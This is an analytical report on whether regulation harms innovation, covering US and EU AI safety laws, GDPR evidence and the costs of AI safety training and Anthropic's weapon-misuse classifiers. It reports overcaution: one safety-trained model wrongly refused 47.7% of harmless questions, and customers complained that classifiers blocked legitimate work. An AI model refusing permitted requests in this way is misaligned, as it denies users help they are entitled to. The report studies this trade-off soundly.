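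Porter and van der Linde wanted regulators to commit to a standard for, say, five years, so that firms would redesign their processes instead of making small adjustments. The sulphur programme shows why this is hard. After 1990, scientists learned that fine particles from sulphur dioxide did far more damage to health than Congress had realised, but Congress had fixed the cap by law and the EPA could not lower it. When the EPA tried to tighten the limits through a separate rule in 2005, a federal court ruled that the agency could not restrict the permits by location as planned. The replacement rules did not use the old permits, and their price fell to almost nothing. Companies that had cut emissions early and saved their permits lost most of the permits' value.

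Chan and colleagues conclude that Congress may have given too much weight to certainty. They discuss a compromise in which the cap would tighten automatically if permits fell below a set price. Firms would not know the future cap, but they would know what would change it. However, a regulator that tightens a rule whenever compliance gets cheaper also reduces the reward for making it cheaper.

Long notice also has a disadvantage. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, say that the European Union's long transition to its ban on combustion engines encouraged carmakers to lobby against the ban instead of preparing for it. Their think tank received support or input for the project from Amazon, Microsoft and several regulators.

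### What AI safety laws prescribe

American state laws on frontier AI mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and manages severe risks. Under SB 53, large developers must also follow the framework they publish, but they decide what to put in it.

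New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

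The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a result. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must "mitigate" serious risks, and providers of AI for high-risk uses, such as grading students, must reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The Act does not define "acceptable" with a number.

| Law | Method | Result | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer chooses | No numerical limit on risk | Safety framework, incident reports within 15 days |
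| New York, RAISE Act | Developer chooses | No numerical limit on risk | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer chooses, with yearly audits from 2028 | No numerical limit on risk | Similar to California and New York |
| EU AI Act | Developer chooses, but codes and standards offer an easier route | Risks mitigated or reduced to an acceptable level | Information for regulators |

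As written, all four follow Porter and van der Linde's first principle, but guidance can turn into a prescribed method. Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models can expect more trust from the Commission, while those that don't can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Meyers and de Streel warn that this may indirectly bring back prescriptive regulation, but later in the same paper they present it as a good example of rewarding companies that cooperate. Both descriptions are fair, and which one applies depends on whether a developer with an equally safe method of its own could use it without being treated with suspicion. The Illinois audits leave developers free to choose their methods if auditors check whether each developer follows its own framework, but a checklist adopted by all auditors would in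 effect prescribe the method.

The state laws do less for the second principle. Once a developer has published its framework and reports its incidents on time, it gains nothing under the law by making its models safer, just as the plant whose scrubber already removed 90% gained nothing by removing more. Meyers and de Streel note that tests of the Porter hypothesis have often found the best results with moderately strict rules. Very lax rules create paperwork without giving firms a reason to change what they do, while very strict ones can drive firms out of the market.

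Disclosure can still put pressure on firms through customers and investors. American law requires factories to publish the amounts of toxic chemicals they release. Ambec and colleagues describe research showing that companies lost market value on the day the first figures came out, and that those whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions most. The companies that cut most may have had the most left to cut. More importantly, the law required quantities that investors could compare, while a safety framework describes a company's plans, which are harder to compare and easier to make look good.

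AI developers don't have much certainty either. In late 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states that had them. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that the order could deter innovation, since companies cannot tell which state laws will survive. The EU has delayed parts of the AI Act because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Companies help write those standards, so Meyers and de Streel worry that the delay will encourage them to work slowly.

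Porter and van der Linde's advice to regulate as late in the chain of production as practical may suit AI badly. They wanted to leave every earlier stage free to innovate. In AI, following this advice would mean regulating the company that adapts a model rather than the one that builds it. In Laufer and colleagues' theoretical model, a weak rule for the adapter alone can lead the builder to stop investing in safety. The state laws avoid this by regulating the builders of frontier models.

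### Why nobody can meter a catastrophe

The sulphur programme depended on monitors that measured emissions continuously at each regulated unit. Plants that exceeded their permits faced automatic penalties. At a 2011 workshop on the programme, one participant recalled opposing the monitors because they were expensive, but later seeing them as central to the programme's legitimacy. A regulator has to consider how a plant reduces its emissions only when it can't measure them reliably.

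No instrument can measure the chance that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose a law limited this chance to one in a million per use. To be 95% confident that a model complied, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use, including use by people trying to cause harm. A few years without a catastrophe would be even weaker evidence of safety, because if the risk were as high as 45% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through five years without one.

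Regulators can use substitutes, such as scores on safety tests, but these are flawed, and developers will work to improve whatever regulators measure. Carmakers cheated on emissions tests even though instruments can measure exhaust gas. Meyers and de Streel add that digital rules often have several aims, such as privacy, security and competition, which no single measurement can cover.

Performance standards are more practical for failures that happen often. A regulator could count how often a chatbot gives patients the wrong dose of a common medicine, set a maximum rate and leave the method to the developer. For rare and extreme harms, regulators may have to require specific precautions, such as strong security around a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), even if this discourages better ideas. This comes close to the exception that Porter and van der Linde made for extremely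 hazardous pollution. A law could reduce the damage to innovation by letting a developer substitute another precaution that it can show is at least as effective, though that again requires a way to compare them.

### Tax credits, procurement and prizes

Governments can also pay for safety instead of requiring it. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor, argues for this in *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026). Strict AI mandates have little political support in the United States, and nobody yet knows enough about AI safety to write very good ones. Rewards could produce some of that knowledge in the meantime.

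The main proposal is a tax credit for safety research. Arbel models it on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave pharmaceutical companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for these diseases in the following decades. The companies already had money, and the credit changed how they spent it. Arbel thinks AI developers are in a similar position and cites OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but provided only 1 to 2%.

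A credit also pays for research that companies would have done anyway. Suppose a developer already spends 100 on safety research, and a 20% credit persuades it to spend 110. Taxpayers pay 22 for 10 of extra research. A credit that applied only to increases in spending would cost 2, though it would give less to developers that had invested early.

Arbel thinks the most serious objection is that safety research is hard to tell from research that makes models more capable. Arbel replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. But developers could divert it simply by relabeling ordinary product work as safety research. Arbel and Mirit Eyal-Cohen propose audits to prevent this. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) also proposes taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spending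 the money on public safety projects.

Governments can reward buyers too. Arbel suggests a tax credit for customers who choose certified AI systems, which would give foreign developers a reason to seek certification as well. The government could also give safer developers priority when it buys AI. Porter and van der Linde wanted governments to be demanding customers, but objected to rules that let companies bid only with "proven" technology, because such rules exclude new technology. A buyer can set a performance standard in a contract without waiting for a law, but still has to check that the product meets the standard.

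Prizes are cheaper. A study for the American government estimated that the Baldrige Award, which honours companies for quality and carries no money, produced benefits worth about 820 times its cost. Arbel also cites a voluntary workplace safety programme whose members have about half the injuries typical of their industries. But companies with good safety records are the most likely to join, so the difference does not show how much the programme reduced injuries.

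The environmental evidence on paying firms is mixed. Benatti and colleagues found that government support for green technology eventually raised heavy polluters' productivity, partly at taxpayers' expense, but Herzer found that it had no significant effect on private environmental research. A tax credit may also persuade careful AI companies to do more, but a reckless one can decline it and still release a dangerous model.

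## What data-protection law did to innovation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer precedent for AI safety rules than limits on factory smoke. It covers anyone who handles personal data, including software companies and AI developers. It mainly requires them to follow certain procedures, because privacy can't be measured the way smoke can. It also applies to companies outside Europe that sell to people there. Most studies of the GDPR support the weak version of the Porter hypothesis but offer little support for the strong one, although some of the largest estimates rest on doubtful comparisons.

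### What the GDPR requires

The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of personal data. It must state its purpose in advance and collect no more than it needs. People can ask to see, correct, delete or move their data. As Martin and von Grafenstein explain in *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), companies must also assess the risks of dangerous uses, report breaches and keep records that prove they have complied. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger.

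These duties resemble the risk assessments, published frameworks and incident reports in AI laws. The GDPR also lets companies largely choose their own methods, as Porter and van der Linde advised, because it sets broad principles and bans almost no use of data outright. It does less to keep uncertainty low, which they also advised, because companies have to guess how regulators will interpret those principles. The law offers formal ways to settle such questions in advance, but regulators have made the procedures so complex that hardly anyone uses them.

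### Profits and patents after 2018

The GDPR took effect across the whole EU at once, so economists could not compare regulated European companies with unregulated ones. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, looked outside the EU. For each industry in each country, they calculated what share of its consumer sales went to people in the EU in 2010, long before the law. They tested whether companies in industries with higher shares did worse from 2018 onward. Suppose software companies in one country make 30% of their consumer sales in the EU, and those in another make 5%. If profits grow by 4% in the first group and 6% in the second, the method attributes the 2-point difference to the GDPR.

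The data cover about 277,000 companies with patents in 31 countries, most of them manufacturers. Across the whole sample, neither profits nor sales changed significantly. Among technology companies, which include telecoms and publishing, profits fell by 2.1% for each standard deviation of exposure, while sales held steady. The law seems to have raised costs without driving customers away. For the same difference in exposure, staff costs rose by about 11% and one-off expenses by about 23%, but routine operating expenses did not rise.

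An earlier version of the research, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), gave much larger figures. It reported that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% on average, and that small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average company. The fall in sales disappeared in several of the paper's own checks. The 2022 version counted all sales to the EU, including sales to other businesses, which involve little personal data. It also included EU companies, whose results might reflect other events in Europe. The published version counts only sales to consumers and leaves EU companies out of its main analysis. The 8% and 2.1% figures are in different units, so they can't be compared directly, but the published version no longer claims that companies in general lost profit.

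Frey and Presidente do not claim that the GDPR caused the remaining loss. They measure exposure by industry, so a company that sells nothing in Europe counts as exposed if others in its industry do. But manufacturers and mining companies showed no similar loss, which makes a general European slump an unlikely explanation. From 2019 the effect was no longer statistically significant, and Frey and Presidente infer that most of the cost was temporary. They may be right, but their sample has only about half as many observations for 2019 as for earlier years and almost none for 2020, so a lasting loss would have been hard to detect.

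Small companies seem to have suffered more. When Frey and Presidente measured size by employment, small companies' loss was about 2 points greater. Measuring size by assets also showed a heavier burden on small companies, but measuring it by sales showed no difference. The database the researchers used contains few small or unproductive companies, so this evidence is fairly weak by itself.

The total number of patents did not change, but privacy-related patents rose, only among companies in industries that relied on EU digital products and services. One patent from this period describes software for managing people's consent to share their data. Those companies also spent more on research, and their profits fell. A likely explanation is that European suppliers raised prices or offered worse products after the law, so their foreign customers developed their own tools.

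This fits the weak version, since the law led some companies to invent things that help with compliance. Privacy patents are too small a share of the total to show whether that work displaced other research. The strong version fares worse, since over the two years or so that the data cover, the most affected companies were less profitable than before. (These figures leave out whatever people gained from better privacy.)

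### Fewer products that are new to the market

In *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023) looked at what companies sold instead of what they patented. They followed 6,190 German firms from 2011 to 2020. All of them had to obey the GDPR, so the comparison relied on a survey question about whether data-protection rules had helped innovation, hindered it or made no difference. About 32% of firms said the rules had hindered innovation, and 4% said they had helped. Blind and colleagues compared these firms with similar ones that reported no effect.

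New products brought in the same share of sales as before, but they were less original. The share from products that were new to the firm but already available from competitors rose by 1.8 percentage points. The share from products that were new to the market fell by 0.9 points, a large drop given that these made up only about 2% of the affected firms' sales. Among firms less than 16 years old, it fell by 3 points. This shift is the opposite of what Porter and van der Linde had expected, which was that strict rules would push firms towards more fundamental innovation.

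Blind and colleagues think that compliance made firms reorganise their data, which revealed ways to improve existing products but used up resources that would have gone into original ones. A 2020 survey of German technology and knowledge-intensive service firms gives this some support, with 36% saying that reviewing their systems had improved their IT routines, although 59% reported higher costs. In the net-cost sum, a firm that improved existing products at the expense of original ones has both an innovation offset and displaced research.

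Martin and von Grafenstein doubt that the offset was worth much. They suggest that firms redesigned products to comply with the law, and that the survey counted the redesigned versions as new even though customers would not pay extra for them. Even firms that called the law an obstacle sold more of these less original products, which is easier to explain if firms made the changes mostly to comply. The survey recorded sales but not profit, so it cannot show whether this explanation is right.

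Asking managers which firms the law affected is also a problem. A manager whose ambitious product has just failed may blame the GDPR, and the firm then counts as affected because its product failed. Affected and unaffected firms had followed similar paths before 2018, which is reassuring, but the managers answered in 2019, when they already knew how some of their projects had turned out.

The same caution applies to opinion surveys. Martin and von Grafenstein report that in 2019, 14% of German companies told Bitkom, a trade association for the digital industry, that the GDPR had stopped innovation projects in the previous year. Every year since 2020, the figure has been at least 56%. The economic research institute ZEW found in 2019 that 35% of companies thought the law had complicated innovation and fewer than 5% thought it had made it easier. These answers make it hard to believe that the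 law did no harm to innovation. They don't show how valuable the lost projects were, or how many companies would have dropped them anyway.

The number of apps on the market is a more direct measure. Blind and colleagues report that Janssen and colleagues (2022) found the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the market. This count gives every lost app equal weight, though some may have been useful products whose developers could not afford to comply, and others may have made money only by collecting the data that the law was meant to protect.

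### AI patents and drug research

*Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) compared US patent records for 48 countries from 2000 to 2019. It found that EU countries produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than expected from the trend elsewhere.

The weakness in Yoon and colleagues' study is that it starts the effect in 2011, when the EU's data-protection supervisor published an opinion on reforming the old rules. The European Commission did not propose the GDPR until 2012, and companies did not have to comply until 2018. Yoon and colleagues argue that inventors anticipated the law, but German firms apparently did not. Blind and colleagues found no effect when they moved the starting date to 2016, and they cite a late-2017 survey in which only 37% of firms in knowledge-intensive services aimed to comply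 fully by the deadline. Yoon and colleagues report that their result also holds with a starting date of 2016 or 2018, but this is a weak test because the gap had already opened by then. The gap may have had more to do with whatever else held back European AI in the early 2010s.

The largest estimate comes from a Finnish study, *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025), which examined 390 drug and biotechnology companies. Four years after a strict privacy law took effect, regulated companies' research spending was about 39% lower than it would otherwise have been. These companies were based in the EU and a few other places with similar laws, such as Japan, while about 90% of the comparison companies were American. Small and medium-sized companies cut research spending by about 50% and large ones by 28%. Companies with no foreign affiliates, which could not move their work elsewhere,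 cut it by 63%.

A privacy law could plausibly do this to drug companies because clinical trials run on patients' data. Koski found no fall among makers of food, drinks, cars and general industrial goods, which use little personal data in research. But that check cannot rule out some other change that affected only the drug industry, and there are reasons to suspect one:

- Spending did not fall significantly until the third year, which for EU companies was 2021. The COVID-19 pandemic was under way, and a surge in American research would look the same in the data as a European decline.
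- In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the agreement that more than 5,300 companies had used to send personal data to the United States. Koski thinks the resulting legal uncertainty may have amplified the effect. If so, part of the 39% is the cost of a rule that changed suddenly.
- The data cover the 2,500 companies that spend most on research worldwide, plus the top 1,000 in the EU. An American company that cuts its research far enough drops out of the data, while a European one that makes the same cut may stay in. This could make American companies look better than they were.

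Koski's direction is believable, but 39% is probably too high to use as an estimate of what the GDPR did by itself.

### The case that innovation did not suffer

Tomić and Dragičević (2026) argue in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* that European regulation gets blamed for problems it did not cause. For each of three EU packages, they counted European Patent Office applications in the field it was meant to affect, then compared growth in the EU and the United States.

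| EU package | Patents counted | EU growth | US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Privacy and security technology | 23% | 47% |
| Green Deal, a set of climate policies | Green technology | 20% | 3% |
| AI Act | Core AI technology | 98% | 79% |

European patenting did not fall after any of the three laws. This is only weak evidence that the laws did not slow innovation, because patenting in these fields was growing in most of the world. A law could have halved the growth rate without causing a decline.

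The privacy patent figures don't clearly support either side of the debate. The GDPR created a market for privacy technology, so Porter's argument should work best here, yet European patents grew only half as fast as American ones. That fits Martin and von Grafenstein's observation that the law created a new compliance-software industry, much of it in the United States. Tomić and Dragičević reply that the EU leads by 71% to 44% if only high-quality patents count, which they define as patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three. But this definition measures international collaboration as much as quality.

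They also built an artificial comparison for the EU from American and Japanese patents, weighted to match the EU's record before 2018. The EU's privacy patenting then fell behind that comparison. When they repeated the exercise for 11 other countries, two fell behind their own comparisons by at least as much, so the EU's shortfall could easily be chance.

The before-and-after comparison for the AI Act shows almost nothing about the law's effect. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, but Tomić and Dragičević date its effect from the Commission's proposal in April 2021. They compare patents in 2021 alone with the average for 2016 to 2020. In a fast-growing field, the latest year will be far above the average of the previous five. Steady growth of 28% a year in the EU and 23% in the United States would produce almost exactly the 98% and 79% in the table, even if nothing had changed in 2021. The figures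 show that AI patenting was growing faster in the EU than in the United States, from a starting point the figures don't include. They cannot show the effect of the Act's duties, because no company had those duties yet. The EU was also spending heavily on AI and computer chips then, and Tomić and Dragičević accept that their result reflects the law and the subsidies together. A real estimate of the Act's effect will need several years of data from after its duties began to apply.

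They estimate that regulation explains only 1.7% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of the economy, with a range from −4.0 to 9.7%. They measure regulation with an OECD index of general product-market rules, such as barriers to entering an industry. The index does not cover the GDPR or the AI Act. They also treat the supply of venture capital as a separate cause, so any harm that regulation did by reducing venture investment would be attributed to venture capital. Other researchers have found that the GDPR reduced venture investment in Europe.

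Tomić and Dragičević are still right that Europe's research gap was already wide in 2005 and did not widen any faster after 2018. Fragmented capital markets, a smaller high-tech sector and lower public research spending are all more plausible main causes than a privacy law.

Martin and von Grafenstein expected their review to find modest effects but concluded that the GDPR has significantly harmed European innovation on balance, although they found serious flaws in several well-known studies. Their conclusion about the direction of the effect is reasonable, but its size is much less certain. The estimated effect on technology companies' profits is small and possibly temporary, and the dramatic figures come from the weaker comparisons. The most consistent finding, which appears in the work on profits, new products and drug research, is that small companies fared worse. The gains seem to have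 gone to companies that were already strong. For example, Martin and von Grafenstein cite research in which the GDPR's demands helped large American financial companies adopt AI, because they had to put their data in order first.

### Where the precedent stops

Privacy law restricts data, which companies use to make their products. Koski cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found that the GDPR led EU companies to store 26% less data and do 15% less computing than American ones. A rule that requires an AI developer to test a model for dangerous behaviour, or to secure it against theft, takes money and time but removes none of the developer's training data. For rules like these, the rise in technology companies' staff costs and one-off expenses is a better guide than the fall in drug research. The fall in drug research would be the better guide if a law made developers remove large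 amounts of useful training data or stopped them from sending data between countries.

The GDPR also deals mostly with harms that happen often. European authorities received 121,165 reports of data breaches in the year to January 2021. With that many cases, regulators can see which precautions fail, and a company that improves its security can expect to avoid some breaches, fines and angry customers. An AI developer, by contrast, may never know that it prevented a catastrophe. The precaution might have no visible return for decades, so a study of profits and patents would count its full cost but miss its benefit.

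## What safety measures cost AI developers

A precaution against a rare disaster may never bring a return, so whether developers take it depends heavily on the burden it imposes. Leike divides this burden into three taxes: lost performance, added expense and delay. Since 2025, researchers have found ways to avoid much of the damage that safety training can do to a model's abilities, and Anthropic has made one of its main safeguards far cheaper to run. Delay is harder to reduce, and it matters more when models improve quickly.

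### Why safety training can reduce ability

The simplest measure of a performance tax is a subtraction:

performance tax = benchmark score before safety training − benchmark score after

If a model solves 70% of the problems in a maths benchmark (a standard set of test questions) before safety training and 65% afterwards, the tax is 5 percentage points. If it solves 72% afterwards, the tax is −2 percentage points.

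Safety training can weaken a language model's other skills because the model keeps all its skills in the same weights. The training shows the model examples of the behaviour its developer wants, such as refusing to help build a weapon, and adjusts the weights to make that behaviour more likely. This may also disturb weights the model needs for other tasks, such as algebra, and ordinary safety training includes nothing to prevent it. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the loss as a form of forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier. They add that poorly chosen training data, excessive caution and the choice of benchmark can also contribute to the measured loss.

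A study by Askell and co-authors (2021) indicated that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits it as the first study of this problem.

### Large losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, can lose a great deal of capability through safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a general-purpose model that other researchers had taught to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with suitable replies. They used two sets of examples. Each reply in DirectRefusal contains a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then a refusal, while the replies in SafeChain contain long reasoning.

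| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful questions it answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose original | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

The reasoning score is the average accuracy on two sets of maths problems and one set of advanced science questions. DirectRefusal made the model very safe but lowered its score by 31 points, more than the 23 it had gained from reasoning training. The short replies may have trained the model to stop reasoning early as well as to refuse. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original model had.

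Two other reasoning models showed the same pattern with DirectRefusal, each losing about 15 points on the science questions. SafeChain's effect on them varied more, and one lost only a point. The other, LIMO32B, lost 8 points and became no safer, since its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The model lost up to half its reasoning score during safety training, which took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. A developer that looked only at its spending would have thought the training almost free.

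Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Later results suggest that this was too pessimistic.

### Methods that shrink the loss

Xie and colleagues suspected that much of the damage came from the style of the examples. Developers often take safety examples from a different AI model, and training on them pulls a model away from its own way of reasoning. In their remedy, distribution-grounded refinement, the model first rewrites the examples in its own words. A filter rejects rewrites that ramble or comment on the task instead of doing it, and the original examples take their place.

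They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model Huang and colleagues had used. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal raised its average safety score from 38.3 to 99.5 but cut its reasoning score from 57.8 to 18.5. Training on rewritten examples raised safety to 96.3 and lowered reasoning only to 48.7, a loss of 9 points instead of 39. Rewriting helped less with STAR-1, a more carefully reasoned set of examples whose original version had done less damage, reducing the loss only from 17 points to 14.

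Sun, Zhang and colleagues changed the training steps instead of the examples. Each step moves the model's weights in some direction. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, uses a few hundred general questions to estimate which directions affect general ability, and removes that part of each safety step:

projected step = safety step − the part of it that affects general ability

Suppose a model had only two weights, and a safety step would change the first by 3 and the second by 4. If general ability depends only on the first weight, the projected step leaves that weight unchanged and still changes the second by 4. The model learns to be safer from a smaller step, and its general ability stays the same. In a real model this is only approximately true, because it holds only for very small steps and for abilities that the general questions cover.

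Sun, Zhang and colleagues put two models through two rounds of safety training, with and without projection. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests on one test and how well it followed instructions on another.

| Model | Measure | Before | After ordinary training | After training with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusing harmful requests | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
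| Qwen2.5-7B | Following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Refusing harmful requests | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Following instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |

Projection almost eliminated the loss in instruction-following for Qwen and more than halved it for Llama. But Qwen's score on a broad test of knowledge fell more with projection (from 73.5 to 70.6) than with ordinary training (from 73.5 to 72.1).

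Their summary score makes projection look better than these results do. It averages the percentage change on ten tests, and for Qwen it is 34% with ordinary training and 43% with projection. But about 7.5 of those 9 points come from a single test of factual questions, on which the model got 0.5% right after ordinary training and 3.0% with projection. It got only 3.3% right before safety training, so a small difference in score becomes a large percentage change. Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores.

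Projection also lengthens one round of training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so a developer accepts a slightly higher development tax to reduce the performance tax. That would be a good trade for most developers, since safety training takes so little time.

### Rewards instead of written refusals

The smallest losses come from a method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tested on models of several sizes. After a brief warm-up on written examples, the model tries out its own answers to harmful requests, and a second AI model scores them. An answer earns a high score if:

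- the reasoning considers whether the request is dangerous;
- neither the reasoning nor the answer contains anything harmful;
- the reasoning and the answer agree;
- the answer offers some safe and useful advice.

The same training also rewards the model for correct answers to maths, coding and general problems. If a safety step would undo some of what the model learns from these problems, the method removes the conflicting part of the step. Otherwise it leaves the step unchanged. Sun, Zhang and colleagues' projection instead removes any overlap with general ability, whether harmful or helpful.

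| Model size (billions of weights) | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Its score for safe reasoning on one test rose from 38.0 to 73.0, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The model's size matters because most experiments of this kind use models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

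The method reportedly eliminates the safety tax, effectively, but the averages hide some losses. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7, and small gains on other tests offset less than half of the drop. The extra training in maths and coding may also have masked damage from the safety training.

The larger drawback was that the model refused more harmless questions. Sun, Liu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight model harmless questions, many worded to resemble dangerous ones. It wrongly refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3% but lowered the model's safety score by about 3 points. The table's safety scores for the 7-billion-weight model match the version trained without those examples. A model's skill at maths doesn't help users whose questions it refuses,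 so a performance tax that leaves out refusals is too low.

### Safety during pretraining

Developers usually add safety training after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether they could start earlier. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text that included about 1% invented documents, in which AI systems turn down tempting chances to misbehave. When asked to choose between a good and a bad action, these models chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary text. On questions about situations that the invented documents did not cover, the rates were 6% and 40%.

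After the same later training, the models given the extra documents averaged 2 to 4 points lower on seven ability tests than the ordinary model. The researchers call this a minimal tax, which is fair given the change in behaviour, but the ordinary model averaged only 49, so 4 points is about a twelfth of its score. Some of the difference may be chance, because each run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, too much computing for the researchers to repeat.

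A developer could use the method without paying for a new pretraining run. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After later training, the model made bad choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the documents had been included throughout. The late addition also reduced ability by 2 points instead of 4. But the tests only involved simple choices between two written options, and a model that picks the right option may still behave badly during a long task.

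### The running cost of Anthropic's classifiers

Some safeguards cost money every time someone uses the model but don't change its weights. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic built to stop people from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Separate AI models called classifiers read the user's request and the reply as the model writes it, and can stop the reply partway through.

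Anthropic did this work to meet commitments in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, not because a law required it. It could therefore choose the method and timetable, so its costs may differ from those of a developer that has to meet a legal deadline.

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the second version adds about 1%. For a developer that spends $100 million a year on computing to serve its users, the safeguard would have added $23.7 million a year at first and would now add about $1 million.

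Most of the saving comes from running the compute-intensive classifier less often. As the protected model writes, it produces internal signals that partly reveal whether the conversation is harmful. A simple check of these signals adds almost no compute, because the model has already produced them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that this check covers every conversation and sends only about 5.5% to the compute-intensive classifier.

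The 1% is Anthropic's estimate for one of its larger models, Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier would add proportionally more to the cost of a cheaper model. But Cunningham and colleagues' direct comparison supports the estimate. It found that the new system needs 3.5% as much computing as the old one, and 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

The safeguard's computing cost rose before it fell. Anthropic's first redesign gave better protection but needed 50% more computing than the original. A two-stage design then cut the cost to 28% of the original, partly through newer models and general engineering, and the check of internal signals later cut it to 3.5%. A regulator measuring the cost after the first redesign would have concluded that the safeguard was getting more expensive.

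In the terms of the Porter hypothesis, the research behind the second version produced a partial innovation offset, worth $22.7 million on the $100 million bill. The developer still has a net cost, because it pays $1 million more than it would without the safeguard, plus the cost of the research.

### Which refusal figures to compare

Anthropic compares two different measures when it says that the new classifiers refuse 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Sharma and colleagues' 0.38% is the increase in refusals compared with a model that had no classifiers. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new classifiers flagged in a month of traffic to a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of those queries may have deserved a refusal.

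Cunningham and colleagues also report both systems' refusals on one measure, the percentage of real queries that each system refused:

| System | Refusals | Refusals per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 0.073% | 730 |
| First redesign | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage design | 0.036% | 360 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 500 |

On this measure, refusals fell by about 32%, not 87%. The final system also refused more often than the two designs before it, so Anthropic gave up some of the improvement to make the system cheaper and more robust.

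These averages cover all users, most of whom never ask about anything close to a weapon. A biologist or a security engineer might run into the safeguards every day. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic loosened some safeguards on its Fable and Mythos models after customers complained about refusals. Anthropic said the safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% less often on cybersecurity for some users. This suggests that the earlier safeguards intervened much more than Anthropic now thinks necessary, but the figures don't measure how many of those interventions were mistakes.

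In the same week, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop a user's task. Such an interruption sets the user back more when the model is several hours into a job than when it is answering a single question.

### Testing and legal compliance

Testing a model for dangerous abilities appears to cost very little compared with training it. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimated that a high-quality set of tests before release would cost about $235,000. That was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4. The figures are two years old, and Wilson presented them as a rough calculation while working for the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for mandatory testing. Even if the tests cost ten times as much, they would have added up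 to 1.2% of Gemini's training cost.

The estimate covers the tests but not what happens if a model fails them. A developer that finds a serious problem may have to retrain the model, build new safeguards or wait, and any of these can cost far more than the test did.

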